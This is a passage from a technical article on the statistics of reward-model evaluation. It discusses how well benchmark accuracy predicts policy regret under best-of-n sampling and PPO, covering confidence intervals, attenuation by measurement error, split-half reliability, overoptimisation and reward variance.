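The follow-up by Deutsch and colleagues found the same pattern in summarisation. BERTScore, which compares summaries using a language model's representations of their words, had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with human ratings over all pairs of 16 systems, but only 0.42 among the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. For ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, the correlation was 0.45 over all pairs and 0.08 for pairs within half a point of each other. Recent papers typically reported improvements of about half a point, so the correlation over all pairs overstated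 how well ROUGE-1 could distinguish the systems researchers were comparing.

Wen and colleagues set the range of quality among their reward models by choosing how many training labels to flip. Flipping more labels for the worst models would probably have raised the correlation without making accuracy better at distinguishing between good reward models. Including deliberately poor reward models makes it easy to get a high correlation with a narrow interval, but a developer choosing from a shortlist needs the correlation among the models on that shortlist.

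Frick and colleagues selected nine popular, high-scoring reward models from RewardBench because these would be the hardest to tell apart. Among them, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with policy performance. The benchmark may mislead developers at the top of the range, but the result could also be chance. If the true correlation among such high-scoring models were 0.3, a sample of nine would still show a negative correlation about 22% of the time.

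### Published correlations and their intervals

Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, includes 16,038 human judgements of response pairs. Their main result is a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between benchmark scores and human ratings of the trained policies. The correlation is calculated from only nine policies, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.22 to 0.95. The human ratings also don't separate all nine policies, since four are rated between 1172 and 1176, each with a margin of error of about ten points either way.

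The correlation of 0.77 may also be too high because of selection. Frick and colleagues identified accuracy on human preferences as the best predictor after comparing many combinations of measure and prompt category, including 49 (seven measures in seven categories) for the human preference data alone. With nine reward models, a single measure unrelated to policy performance would reach 0.77 less than 1% of the time, but the best of 49 such measures, if independent, would reach it about 30% of the time. The actual measures overlap substantially, so the true risk is lower. The Fisher interval does not account for this selection.

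*R-Align* is much less favourable to accuracy. It reports Pearson correlations of 0.366, 0.382 and 0.220 between accuracy on three benchmarks and average policy performance, but correlations above 0.92 for its own measure, the share of comparisons in which a reward model both picks the right response and gives a sound reason.

The scores in the paper imply that the correlations were calculated from seven reward models. Six are versions of two Qwen3 language models, and the seventh is RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed during training. These seven reproduce all three accuracy correlations if the collapsed policy's average score was about 54.8. Leaving out RRM-32B raises the accuracy correlations to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, it also lowers the new measure's correlation from 0.947 to 0.90, so most of the contrast with accuracy disappears.

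RRM-32B still belongs in the analysis, because such studies look for reward models that have good accuracy but produce disastrous policies. However, the estimate of how well accuracy predicts performance depends almost entirely on how common these reward models are, and one case out of seven provides little information about that.

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on simulated counselling sessions. It compares how well two benchmarks predict best-of-16 results for responses from four language models, with quality measured by similarity to a reference counsellor's response. The Spearman correlation with these results was 0.700 for the paper's own benchmark and 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values, about 0.036 and 0.067, correspond to a sample of nine reward models.

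The table gives Fisher intervals for all these results. The intervals for Wen and colleagues are based on the nine proxies available for each gold model. Combining ten gold models would make the true intervals somewhat narrower.

| Study | Test data | N | Optimisation | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 2,733 RewardBench prompts | 9 | Best-of-1,280 | 0.753 (Spearman) | 0.07 to 0.96 |
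| Wen and colleagues | 2,733 RewardBench prompts | 9 | PPO | 0.610 (Spearman) | −0.16 to 0.92 |
| Frick and colleagues | 16,038 response pairs | 9 | Direct preference optimisation | 0.77 (Pearson) | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| *R-Align* | HelpSteer3 | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.366 (Pearson) | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| *R-Align* | RewardBench 2 | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.382 (Pearson) | −0.52 to 0.88 |
| *R-Align* | Preference Proxy Evaluations | 7 | Reinforcement learning | 0.220 (Pearson) | −0.64 to 0.83 |
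| Zhou and colleagues | *PRMB*, 13,893 prompts | 9 | Best-of-16 | 0.700 (Spearman) | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Zhou and colleagues | RewardBench 2, 1,865 prompts | 9 | Best-of-16 | 0.633 (Spearman) | −0.13 to 0.93 |

The interval for the correlation of 0.700 includes zero even though the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is calculated assuming a true correlation of zero, whereas the interval uses the Bonett–Wright constant, which gives a larger standard error for stronger correlations. With nine reward models, the choice of approximation can determine whether a result counts as significant.

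The correlations of 0.77 from Frick and colleagues and 0.366 from *R-Align* differ by only about one standard error on the Fisher scale, a gap that sampling error alone could easily produce. The studies' different training methods, benchmarks and reward models may well affect the correlation, but samples of nine and seven are too small to show it.

Comparing two benchmarks on the same reward models requires a separate test, because the two correlations share the same policy outcomes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that *PRMB* is the more reliable predictor, but the gap between 0.700 and 0.633 is tiny for nine reward models. The sums of squared rank differences behind these Spearman correlations are 36 and 44. Swapping two neighbouring reward models in one benchmark's ranking would close the gap if their policies were four places apart in the ranking by downstream performance.

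Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test for such comparisons. A version suited to a few reward models standardises the scores on both benchmarks, swaps the two scores for a random selection of reward models, and recalculates the difference between the correlations. Nine reward models allow only 512 selections, so a computer can try them all. In a simulation with 16 summarisation systems, Deutsch and colleagues compared ROUGE-1 with a deliberately worsened version that ignored some of each summary's words. Williams' test, a standard alternative, almost never detected the difference. The permutation test they used, which swapped the scores of individual summaries, detected it more often.

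## Why the correlation rises and then flattens as the test set grows

Random error in accuracy or in NDR weakens the correlation between them. With a small test set, measured accuracy contains a lot of error and the correlation is low. Adding prompts reduces this error, so the correlation rises, but each additional prompt reduces it by less, so the curve flattens. The level it reaches depends on how closely true accuracy and true regret are related, and on how precisely the study measured regret.

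### The attenuation formula

Statisticians call this weakening attenuation. Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation that bears his name, published a formula for it in 1904.

Suppose measured accuracy is A + e, where A is a reward model's true accuracy and e is an error, and measured NDR is R + f, where R is the true NDR and f is an error. If the errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the true values, they don't change the expected covariance between the two measurements. But they increase the variance of each measurement across reward models, which for accuracy becomes Var(A) + Var(e). The errors therefore increase the denominator of the Pearson correlation without changing the expected numerator. *Accounting for Experimental Noise* gives this derivation for measurements of mRNA and protein in yeast.

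The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences:

reliability of accuracy = Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(e)).

The reliability of NDR has the same form, and together they give

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy × reliability of NDR).

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.57.

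Adding reward models does not remove this bias. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, simulated two quantities with a true correlation of 0.8, each with an error variance three quarters as large as its true variance. Each quantity then has a reliability of 0.57, and the expected correlation is 0.46. With errors of this size, a study of 1,000 reward models would produce a precise estimate near 0.46 rather than the true 0.8. In a small study, sampling noise can also push the observed correlation above the value from the formula, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) points out for a similar limit.

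### The shape of the curve

Only error that the reward models don't share affects the correlation. Let v be its effective variance per prompt, and S the standard deviation of true accuracy across the reward models. With m prompts, the error variance is v/m, so

reliability of accuracy = S² / (S² + v/m) = m / (m + v/S²).

The reliability reaches one half when the number of prompts is v/S². A researcher can estimate v from how often two reward models disagree. If their remaining errors are independent, the error variance of the gap between them is 2v/m. The earlier formula for comparing two reward models gives this variance as about q/m, where q is the share of prompts that exactly one of them judges correctly. So v is about q/2, or 0.1 for a disagreement rate of 20%.

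The table uses this value and assumes that the correlation would reach 0.75 with unlimited prompts.

| Prompts | Reliability if S is 3 points | Expected correlation | Reliability if S is 1 point | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 2,733 | 0.96 | 0.735 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.746 | 0.91 | 0.715 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

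If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation has almost stopped rising by 2,733 prompts, the size of Wen and colleagues' collection, and going to 10,000 adds only 0.011. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the correlation at 2,733 prompts is still 0.11 below its limit, and going to 10,000 adds 0.07. The same test set can therefore be more than large enough for one group of reward models and too small for another whose accuracies are closer together.

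For large m, the remaining distance to the limit is roughly the limit multiplied by v/(2S²m), so doubling the number of prompts halves that distance. Getting within 0.01 of the limit takes about 4,100 prompts in the first case and 37,000 in the second. *A standard for test reliability in group research* notes that raising reliability above 0.80 has a limited effect on a study's results. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes about 440 prompts in the first case and 4,000 in the second, and the correlation is then already at 89% of its limit.

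The curve would flatten even if accuracy predicted regret perfectly and the study measured regret without error. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected correlations would then be 0.69, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99 at the four test-set sizes. A flattening curve is therefore not evidence that accuracy predicts regret poorly.

The table keeps the limit at 0.75 in both cases to isolate the effect of measurement error. In practice, choosing reward models of more similar quality would also weaken the true correlation. Cutting the spread from 3 points to 1 would reduce a true correlation of 0.75 to 0.35, according to the earlier formula for range restriction.

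Adding responses to each prompt lowers v, which brings the correlation closer to the same limit. If a better division of a fixed number of responses reduces the error variance by a fifth, and the spread is 3 points, the correlation rises by 0.03 for a test as precise as the table's 100-prompt test, by 0.013 for 500 prompts, and by 0.003 for 2,733. Wen and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of more responses over more prompts shrank in larger test sets, and ordinary sampling error is enough to produce this pattern.

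### The height of the plateau

With unlimited prompts, the reliability of accuracy is 1 and the formula becomes

plateau = true correlation × √(reliability of NDR).

A low plateau can come from a weak relationship between accuracy and regret or from noisy measurements of regret. Suppose true NDRs have a standard deviation of 0.15 across reward models, and PPO runs with the same reward model vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. If we ignore evaluation error, the reliability of NDR from a single run is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.01), or 0.69. With a true correlation of 0.90, the observed correlation would level off at 0.90 × √0.69, or 0.75.

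Other combinations produce the same plateau, but they respond differently to extra training runs:

| True correlation | Reliability of NDR from one run | Plateau with 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

With one run per reward model, the three curves are identical at every number of prompts, so we could not tell them apart by enlarging the accuracy test.

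Heineman and colleagues observed a similar plateau when they used small language models to predict how larger ones would rank. When they used random subsets of each benchmark's questions, results improved up to about 1,000 questions, after which some benchmarks gained little. For a benchmark of 33,000 AI-generated questions, their signal-to-noise measure levelled off at about 2,000 questions, which they attribute to large fluctuations in the benchmark's scores between training checkpoints. A 1,000-question sample of ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, predicted the ranking better than all of MMLU, despite having 90% fewer questions.

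A judge's consistent biases, which more prompts cannot remove, can lower the plateau too. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this effect with nine AI judges and 42 systems (14 language models, each with three prompt configurations). On MT-Bench questions, the reliability of one judge's scores could not exceed 0.60, however many questions it scored. The limit was 0.80 with only the six current models as judges. Even a perfect predictor of policy quality would correlate with such scores at no more than 0.77 or 0.89, the square roots of these limits. Having the judges compare two answers directly, instead of scoring one at a time, raised the reliability limit to 0.986 in a test with 11 systems.

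These figures come from systems that differ widely. Policies trained from one base model are usually more alike, so their scores could be less reliable.

### Split-half reliability

A researcher can estimate the reliability of accuracy by dividing the prompts at random into two halves, measuring every reward model's accuracy on each half, and correlating the two sets of accuracies. This correlation is the reliability of a test half as long. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the full length:

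reliability of the full test = 2h / (1 + h),

where h is the correlation between the halves. With 500 prompts and the values used for the first curve, each half has 250 prompts and h is 0.69 on average. The formula gives 0.82 for the full test, as in the table.

More generally, making a test K times as long changes its reliability from *p* to K*p* / (1 + (K − 1)*p*). The same formula gives the reliability of an average over K training runs, and was used to calculate the columns for three and ten runs above.

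One random split can be unrepresentative, so researchers average the results over many splits. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024) tested more than 250 people on 14 cognitive tasks and used 1,000 splits for each number of trials. Their participants correspond to reward models and their trials to prompts. They rewrote the Spearman–Brown formula around a single convergence coefficient, which shows how quickly reliability rises with more trials. For accuracy, the corresponding quantity is v/S².

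To estimate the reliability of NDR under PPO, a researcher has to correlate results from separate training runs. Splitting the evaluation prompts is not enough, because both halves test the same trained policy and so share the random variation from its training run. In the example with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.10, splitting 2,733 evaluation prompts would suggest a reliability of about 0.99, although the real figure is below 0.7. Kadlec and colleagues make a similar distinction between splitting one person's trials and retesting that person on another day, which also picks up changes in attention and motivation.

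Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used split halves to check whether noise could explain a missing correlation. They found that placing meaningless text before exam questions changed different language models' performance on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Each change was estimated from only 20 answers with the text and 20 without it, so noise could have hidden a real correlation. But the correlation between halves was at least 0.60 for all eight models, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of at least 0.75 for the full data. With that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as at least 0.22.

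### Correcting for attenuation

Turning the attenuation formula around gives an estimate of the true correlation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of accuracy × reliability of NDR).

For an observed correlation of 0.64 and reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.69, the corrected value is 0.90.

A researcher can also correct for error in only one variable. Dividing 0.64 by √0.73 gives 0.75, which estimates where the correlation would plateau with unlimited prompts and no further training runs. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a one-sided correction to compare relationships between personality scales in people and in language models. It corrects only the human correlations, because the language models' scores have no equivalent measurement error.

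The correction requires good estimates of both reliabilities, which a study with few reward models cannot provide. Suppose ten reward models have two PPO runs each, and the estimated reliability of the two-run average is 0.70. If the true NDRs and the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true reliability extends from below zero to 0.92. Correcting for noise in NDR could therefore mean raising the correlation by as little as 4% or by an arbitrarily large amount. If the true reliability were 0.50, the estimate would be zero or negative about 16% of the time, and the correction could not be computed because it divides by the square root of the reliability.

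Reliability estimates just above zero are also a problem, because dividing by a tiny number makes the corrected correlation enormous. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of how difficult training images are for a neural network, separately for 100 classes of about 500 images each. They estimated the reliabilities from two training runs. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude, and the largest was about 24,000. They also prove that the expected squared error of the correction is infinite under fairly general conditions, even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs.

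Less extreme errors are also common. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* describes a simulation with realistic values from psychological tests of self-control. The true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

Some researchers replace any corrected correlation above 1 with 1, but this makes an impossible result look like a perfect correlation. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, the capped correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the uncorrected correlation. Li and Ni propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval. With 500 units, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 20 units, their method made no correction in 94% of cases.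 For ten reward models with two runs each, their rule would allow a correction only if the estimated reliability of the two-run average exceeded about 0.57.

### Errors shared by accuracy and regret

The attenuation formula also assumes that the error in accuracy is independent of the error in NDR. If the two errors have a correlation of c, the expected correlation becomes

true correlation × √(p_A × p_R) + c × √((1 − p_A)(1 − p_R)),

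where p_A and p_R are the reliabilities of accuracy and NDR. Errors that tend to go in the same direction raise the observed correlation, and errors in opposite directions lower it.

Correcting for attenuation can make this worse. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30, both reliabilities are 0.50, and the correlation between the errors, c, is 0.30. Attenuation reduces the correlation to 0.15 and the shared error adds 0.15, so the observed value equals the true 0.30. The correction then divides it by 0.50 and gives 0.60, twice the true value. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors of their two difficulty measures when both came from the same training run, so they took each measure from a different run before correcting.

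Accuracy and regret share errors when a study measures both on the same prompts, as Wen and colleagues did. If many of these prompts happen to suit one reward model, that model's accuracy and NDR will both be higher than on new prompts. This can inflate an estimate of the correlation in general, but it does not matter when estimating the correlation on these particular prompts. Variation between PPO seeds affects NDR but not accuracy, so it is not a shared error.

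Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o replace a growing share of the accuracy prompts with either reworded versions or new prompts in the same category. The Spearman correlation fell steadily under PPO but was less affected under best-of-n sampling. Shared error could explain part of the fall. But the best-of-n results also share prompts with the accuracy test, so shared error should cause a similar fall there. PPO may depend more on the exact prompts.

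Zhang and colleagues correlated a language model's uncertainty about each question with the squared change in its performance after they added meaningless text. The Spearman correlation was 0.66 when both measures used the same answers and 0.21 when each used separate answers. Part of this drop is attenuation, because splitting the answers leaves fewer for each measure. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even a perfect relationship would have given about 0.43 with separate answers, so the corrected correlation is about 0.49, still well below 0.66.

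### Rank correlations

The attenuation formula is exact for the expected covariance and variances used to compute the Pearson correlation, but only approximate for rank correlations. An error changes a reward model's rank only if it moves the model's score past another model's, so the effect on a rank correlation depends on the gaps between neighbouring scores as well as on the variances.

The approximation is close for the Spearman correlation when accuracy and NDR are normally distributed and there are many reward models. A Pearson correlation of 0.75 then corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.73 and a Kendall correlation of 0.54. With 100 prompts and a spread of 3 points, error in accuracy multiplies the Pearson correlation by 0.69, the Spearman correlation by 0.68 and the Kendall correlation by 0.64. The approximation can be much worse with nine or ten unevenly spaced reward models.

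## Why accuracy may fail to predict regret however large the test set

With unlimited prompts and an exact measure of regret, the observed correlation would equal the true one. If the true rank correlation is below 1, some reward models lead to worse policies than less accurate ones do, and more test data would not reveal which. This cannot happen in a simple model of reward errors, so each way real reward models differ from that simple model is a possible cause.

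### A model in which accuracy determines regret

Suppose the gold scores of a policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed, and the proxy's score for each response is the gold score plus independent normal noise. Let c be the correlation between proxy and gold scores over these responses.

To find the accuracy, take two responses and write u for the difference between their gold scores, in standard units. The difference between their proxy scores is then c × u + √(1 − c²) × w, where w is an independent standard normal variable. Plot u and w as the coordinates of a point, which is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The gold reward model prefers the first response on one side of a line through the origin. The proxy prefers it on one side of a second line, at an angle of arccos(c) to the first. They disagree only in the two wedges between the lines, which cover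 a share arccos(c)/π of all directions. Therefore

accuracy = 1 − arccos(c)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π.

The same correlation, c, determines how much gold reward the policy gains. If a response's proxy score is p above average, its gold score is on average only c² × p above average, because the rest of the proxy score's excess is noise.

The NDR divides the real gain by the gain from optimising the gold reward model. The best of n candidates scores the same number of standard deviations above average whichever reward model is used to choose it. The proxy's scores have 1/c times the standard deviation of the gold scores, so the apparent gain is 1/c times the gain from using the gold model. The real gain is c² times the apparent gain, so the NDR is c.

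| Accuracy | NDR (c) | Real share of the apparent gain (c²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

In this model, accuracy determines the NDR for every n. A more accurate reward model always leads to less regret, so the true Spearman correlation is 1. The relationship is slightly curved, but the Pearson correlation is above 0.99 for accuracies spread evenly between 60% and 80%.

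Wen and colleagues studied the same model. They wrote accuracy as an integral, solved it numerically, and plotted it against c², which they call the degree of overoptimisation. When they added their best-of-n results to the plot, some gold-proxy pairs were outliers from the curve.

### Signs that the model is wrong

Independent normal noise can slow the rise in gold reward but cannot make it fall, because the expected gain grows with n for any positive c. Wen and colleagues saw almost no decline in gold reward as n increased when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels. When they instead used a gold model trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward eventually fell for nearly all proxies, including some about as accurate as proxies evaluated against the first gold model.

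The model also implies that swapping the gold and proxy reward models leaves the NDR unchanged, since c is the same in both directions. In the experiment, the NDRs were not obviously symmetric under either best-of-n sampling or PPO. Measurement error would produce some asymmetry, though probably not much in best-of-n results averaged over 2,733 prompts.

Even if the model relating accuracy to NDR held for every prompt, it could fail for the average across prompts. Accuracy weights all prompts equally, whereas the NDR gives more weight to prompts on which the responses differ a lot in gold reward. Suppose the standard deviation of gold scores is 3 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. Reward model A has an accuracy of 80% on the first half and 60% on the second, and reward model B has the reverse. Both have an overall accuracy of 70%, but A's NDR is 0.68 and B's is 0.43. A larger test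 set with the same mix of prompts would only confirm that their accuracies are equal.

### Rare errors among the highest-scoring responses

Best-of-n sampling and PPO select for responses with unusually high proxy scores, so a few large errors among these responses can matter more than many errors elsewhere. For example, a proxy might fit the normal model with an accuracy of 70%, except that one response in 500 contains a phrase that earns it the maximum score regardless of its quality. We assume that the gold quality of these responses is average.

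Only one pair in 250 includes such a response, and accuracy on those pairs drops from 70% to 50%, so overall accuracy falls by just 0.08 percentage points. In best-of-16 sampling, the flaw rarely matters, because 97% of the time none of the 16 candidates contains the phrase. But with 1,280 candidates, at least one contains the phrase 92% of the time, and the proxy selects such a candidate. The NDR falls from 0.59 to about 0.05. Detecting the drop in accuracy would take about 25,000 prompts, and a researcher who detected it would have no reason to think such a small difference mattered.

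Ordinary test sets contain few of the responses that strong optimisation selects. The table assumes 13,665 randomly sampled responses, which is the size of Wen and colleagues' test set with five responses per prompt.

| Candidates in best-of-n sampling | Tested responses expected in the top 1 in n | Comparisons expected between two such responses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 854 | 107 |
| 64 | 214 | 7 |
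| 1,280 | 11 | 0.02 |

At n = 1,280, the test would probably include no comparison between two responses from the top of the range. The number of such responses grows only in proportion to the test set, so getting 1,000 from the top 1 in 1,280 would take about 1.3 million random samples.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error on the test distribution guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still produce a policy with high regret. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point does not remove the problem. They define error as an expectation over the whole distribution, so the result holds even with an unlimited test set. However, it covers the worst case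 and does not show how often ordinary reward models behave this way.

### Which responses the test compares

If errors matter more on some responses than on others, the choice of test responses should affect how well accuracy predicts regret. Wen and colleagues tested this by generating many responses to each prompt, ranking them by gold reward, and dividing the ranking into bins. They then built test sets by drawing all the better responses from one bin and all the worse responses from another.

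The correlation for best-of-n sampling was higher when the better responses came from the middle of the ranking and the worse ones from lower down. The correlation for PPO was higher when the better responses came from near the top and the worse ones from the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively and so depends more on how the proxy orders very good responses. Their explanation is plausible, but the choice of bins also changes the difficulty of the comparisons. If the two bins are far apart, every reward model gets most pairs right, so their accuracies are hard to tell apart.

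They also compared responses from different language models. The table shows the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the NDR, averaged over 64 draws for each set of new responses.

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3-8B, the initial policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |

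The original responses predicted best-of-n results better than any new set. For PPO, they came second to responses from the initial policy, which is the one to be optimised. Wen and colleagues conclude that test responses may not need to come from that policy. Their data support this for best-of-n sampling, where the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation, but not for PPO.

The choice of test prompts also matters. Wen and colleagues calculated accuracy and regret separately for five categories of prompt. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n regret on mathematics, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. A large test set without mathematics would therefore have predicted mathematical performance poorly.

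Matching the categories was less useful under PPO. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with regret on mathematics, lower than the correlation for accuracy on any other category. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO training. This cannot happen in best-of-n sampling, which treats each prompt separately.

### Sixteen test designs for the same problems

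*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) provides stronger evidence that the content of a test can matter more than its size. In it, Kim, Kang and colleagues scored 14 public reward models on 16 versions of a mathematics test. All the versions used problems from the 500-problem set MATH500, but the correct and incorrect solutions came from different sources.

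They compared the scores with γ, a measure of overoptimisation. To calculate γ, they plotted the quality of the selected solutions against the strength of best-of-n selection, up to about 1,000 candidates, with one curve for selection by the proxy and another for selection by the gold standard. They then divided the area between the curves by the area under the gold curve. As long as the proxy's curve stays below the gold curve, γ is 1 minus an NDR averaged over the strengths of selection.

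The table shows how well some of the designs predicted γ when the gold standard was the correctness of the final answer. The values are r², the squared Pearson correlation.

| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | Incorrect solutions per problem | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | From GPT-4 before RLHF | 1 | 0.03 |
| The same, rewritten by GPT-4o | From GPT-4 before RLHF | 1 | 0.18 |
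| Rewritten by GPT-4o | From a random model | 1 | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | 3 | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | From random models | 3 | 0.92 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | From random models | 9 | 0.94 |

The correlation ranges from 0.18 to 0.97. The first row reproduces the mathematics part of RewardBench, and adding more problems of that kind would not have raised its correlation much. In the fourth and fifth rows, three versions of one solution in different styles predicted γ far worse than three solutions from different models, so extra responses help only if they differ in substance.

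The first design failed largely because the correct solutions were written by people and averaged 219 tokens, while the incorrect ones were machine-written and averaged 407. A small reward model, oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, scored 95.1% on this test. Its score dropped to 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step, which suggests that it had been favoring shorter answers. In best-of-64 sampling with one of the two policies, using this model solved 26.2% of the MATH500 problems, the worst result of the 14 reward models. The reward model with the best result solved 56.2%, but had scored only 79.9% on the original test.

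Kim and colleagues also found that the design that best predicts γ does not always best predict PPO performance. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. They warn against designing a benchmark purely to match γ. With only nine or ten reward models in each PPO comparison, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance. The gap between 0.03 and 0.94 is much harder to attribute to chance, even though the larger figure is the best of many designs.

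### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses. PPO and related methods also use the size of the score differences, so if all the likely responses score nearly the same, the policy hardly changes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this effect using reward variance. For two responses a and b sampled independently from the policy,

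reward variance = ½ × average of (r(a) − r(b))².

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the training time needed to raise reward by a given amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both proxy and gold reward.

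A perfectly accurate reward model ranks every response correctly, but it can still have arbitrarily low reward variance, meaning that it gives almost equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a much less accurate one. Best-of-n sampling does not have this problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

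To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less computation than PPO. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The sixth was artificial and kept the gold model's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. They put all the rewards on the same scale to make the variances comparable. The last column gives the only order that fits the Spearman correlations they report.

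| Training pairs from the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Rank by gold-reward gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Artificial reward model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

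The gain in gold reward had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with reward variance, 0.20 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.54 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The artificial reward model came fifth despite its perfect accuracy.

Much of this contrast comes from the artificial model. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the other five models identically, so each has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the gain. The experiment confirms that an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly, but it doesn't show that reward variance is the better predictor among ordinary reward models. It does suggest that accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading, since its correlation with the gain is still −0.3 without the artificial model.

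The order of the reward models, and therefore the true correlation between accuracy and regret, can also depend on how long the policy is trained. In the first few epochs, training on some proxies raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward model itself (an NDR above 1). With longer training, gold reward under a proxy levels off sooner and may fall.

The best reward model can also depend on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's likely responses well and another's poorly. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and found that the best reward model depended on the initial policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it increased proxy reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to increase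 gold reward the most. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score cannot rank them correctly for every policy.

### Errors that do no harm

Some ranking errors have little effect on training, and others help. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy in which the score that determines a response's probability changes at the rate

(probability of the response) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

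A response that scores below the average becomes less likely, so it usually matters little whether the proxy ranks two such responses correctly. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect, because the response's probability multiplies the whole expression.

The formula also shows how an error in the proxy can help. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.64. At first, the mediocre response's score grows about 175 times as fast as the best one's, so the policy settles on the mediocre response and may take a very long time to leave it. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, only the best response is above average, and the policy moves directly towards it. This proxy is less accurate, but gold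 reward reaches a high level sooner.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to define harm-aware accuracy. A reward model gets credit for a comparison if it ranks the responses correctly, as usual, or if it scores every worse response below the policy's average proxy score. Suppose the average is 2.0 and the better response scores 1.0. If the worse response scores 1.5, the comparison is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the worse response scores 2.5, the comparison is an error under both.

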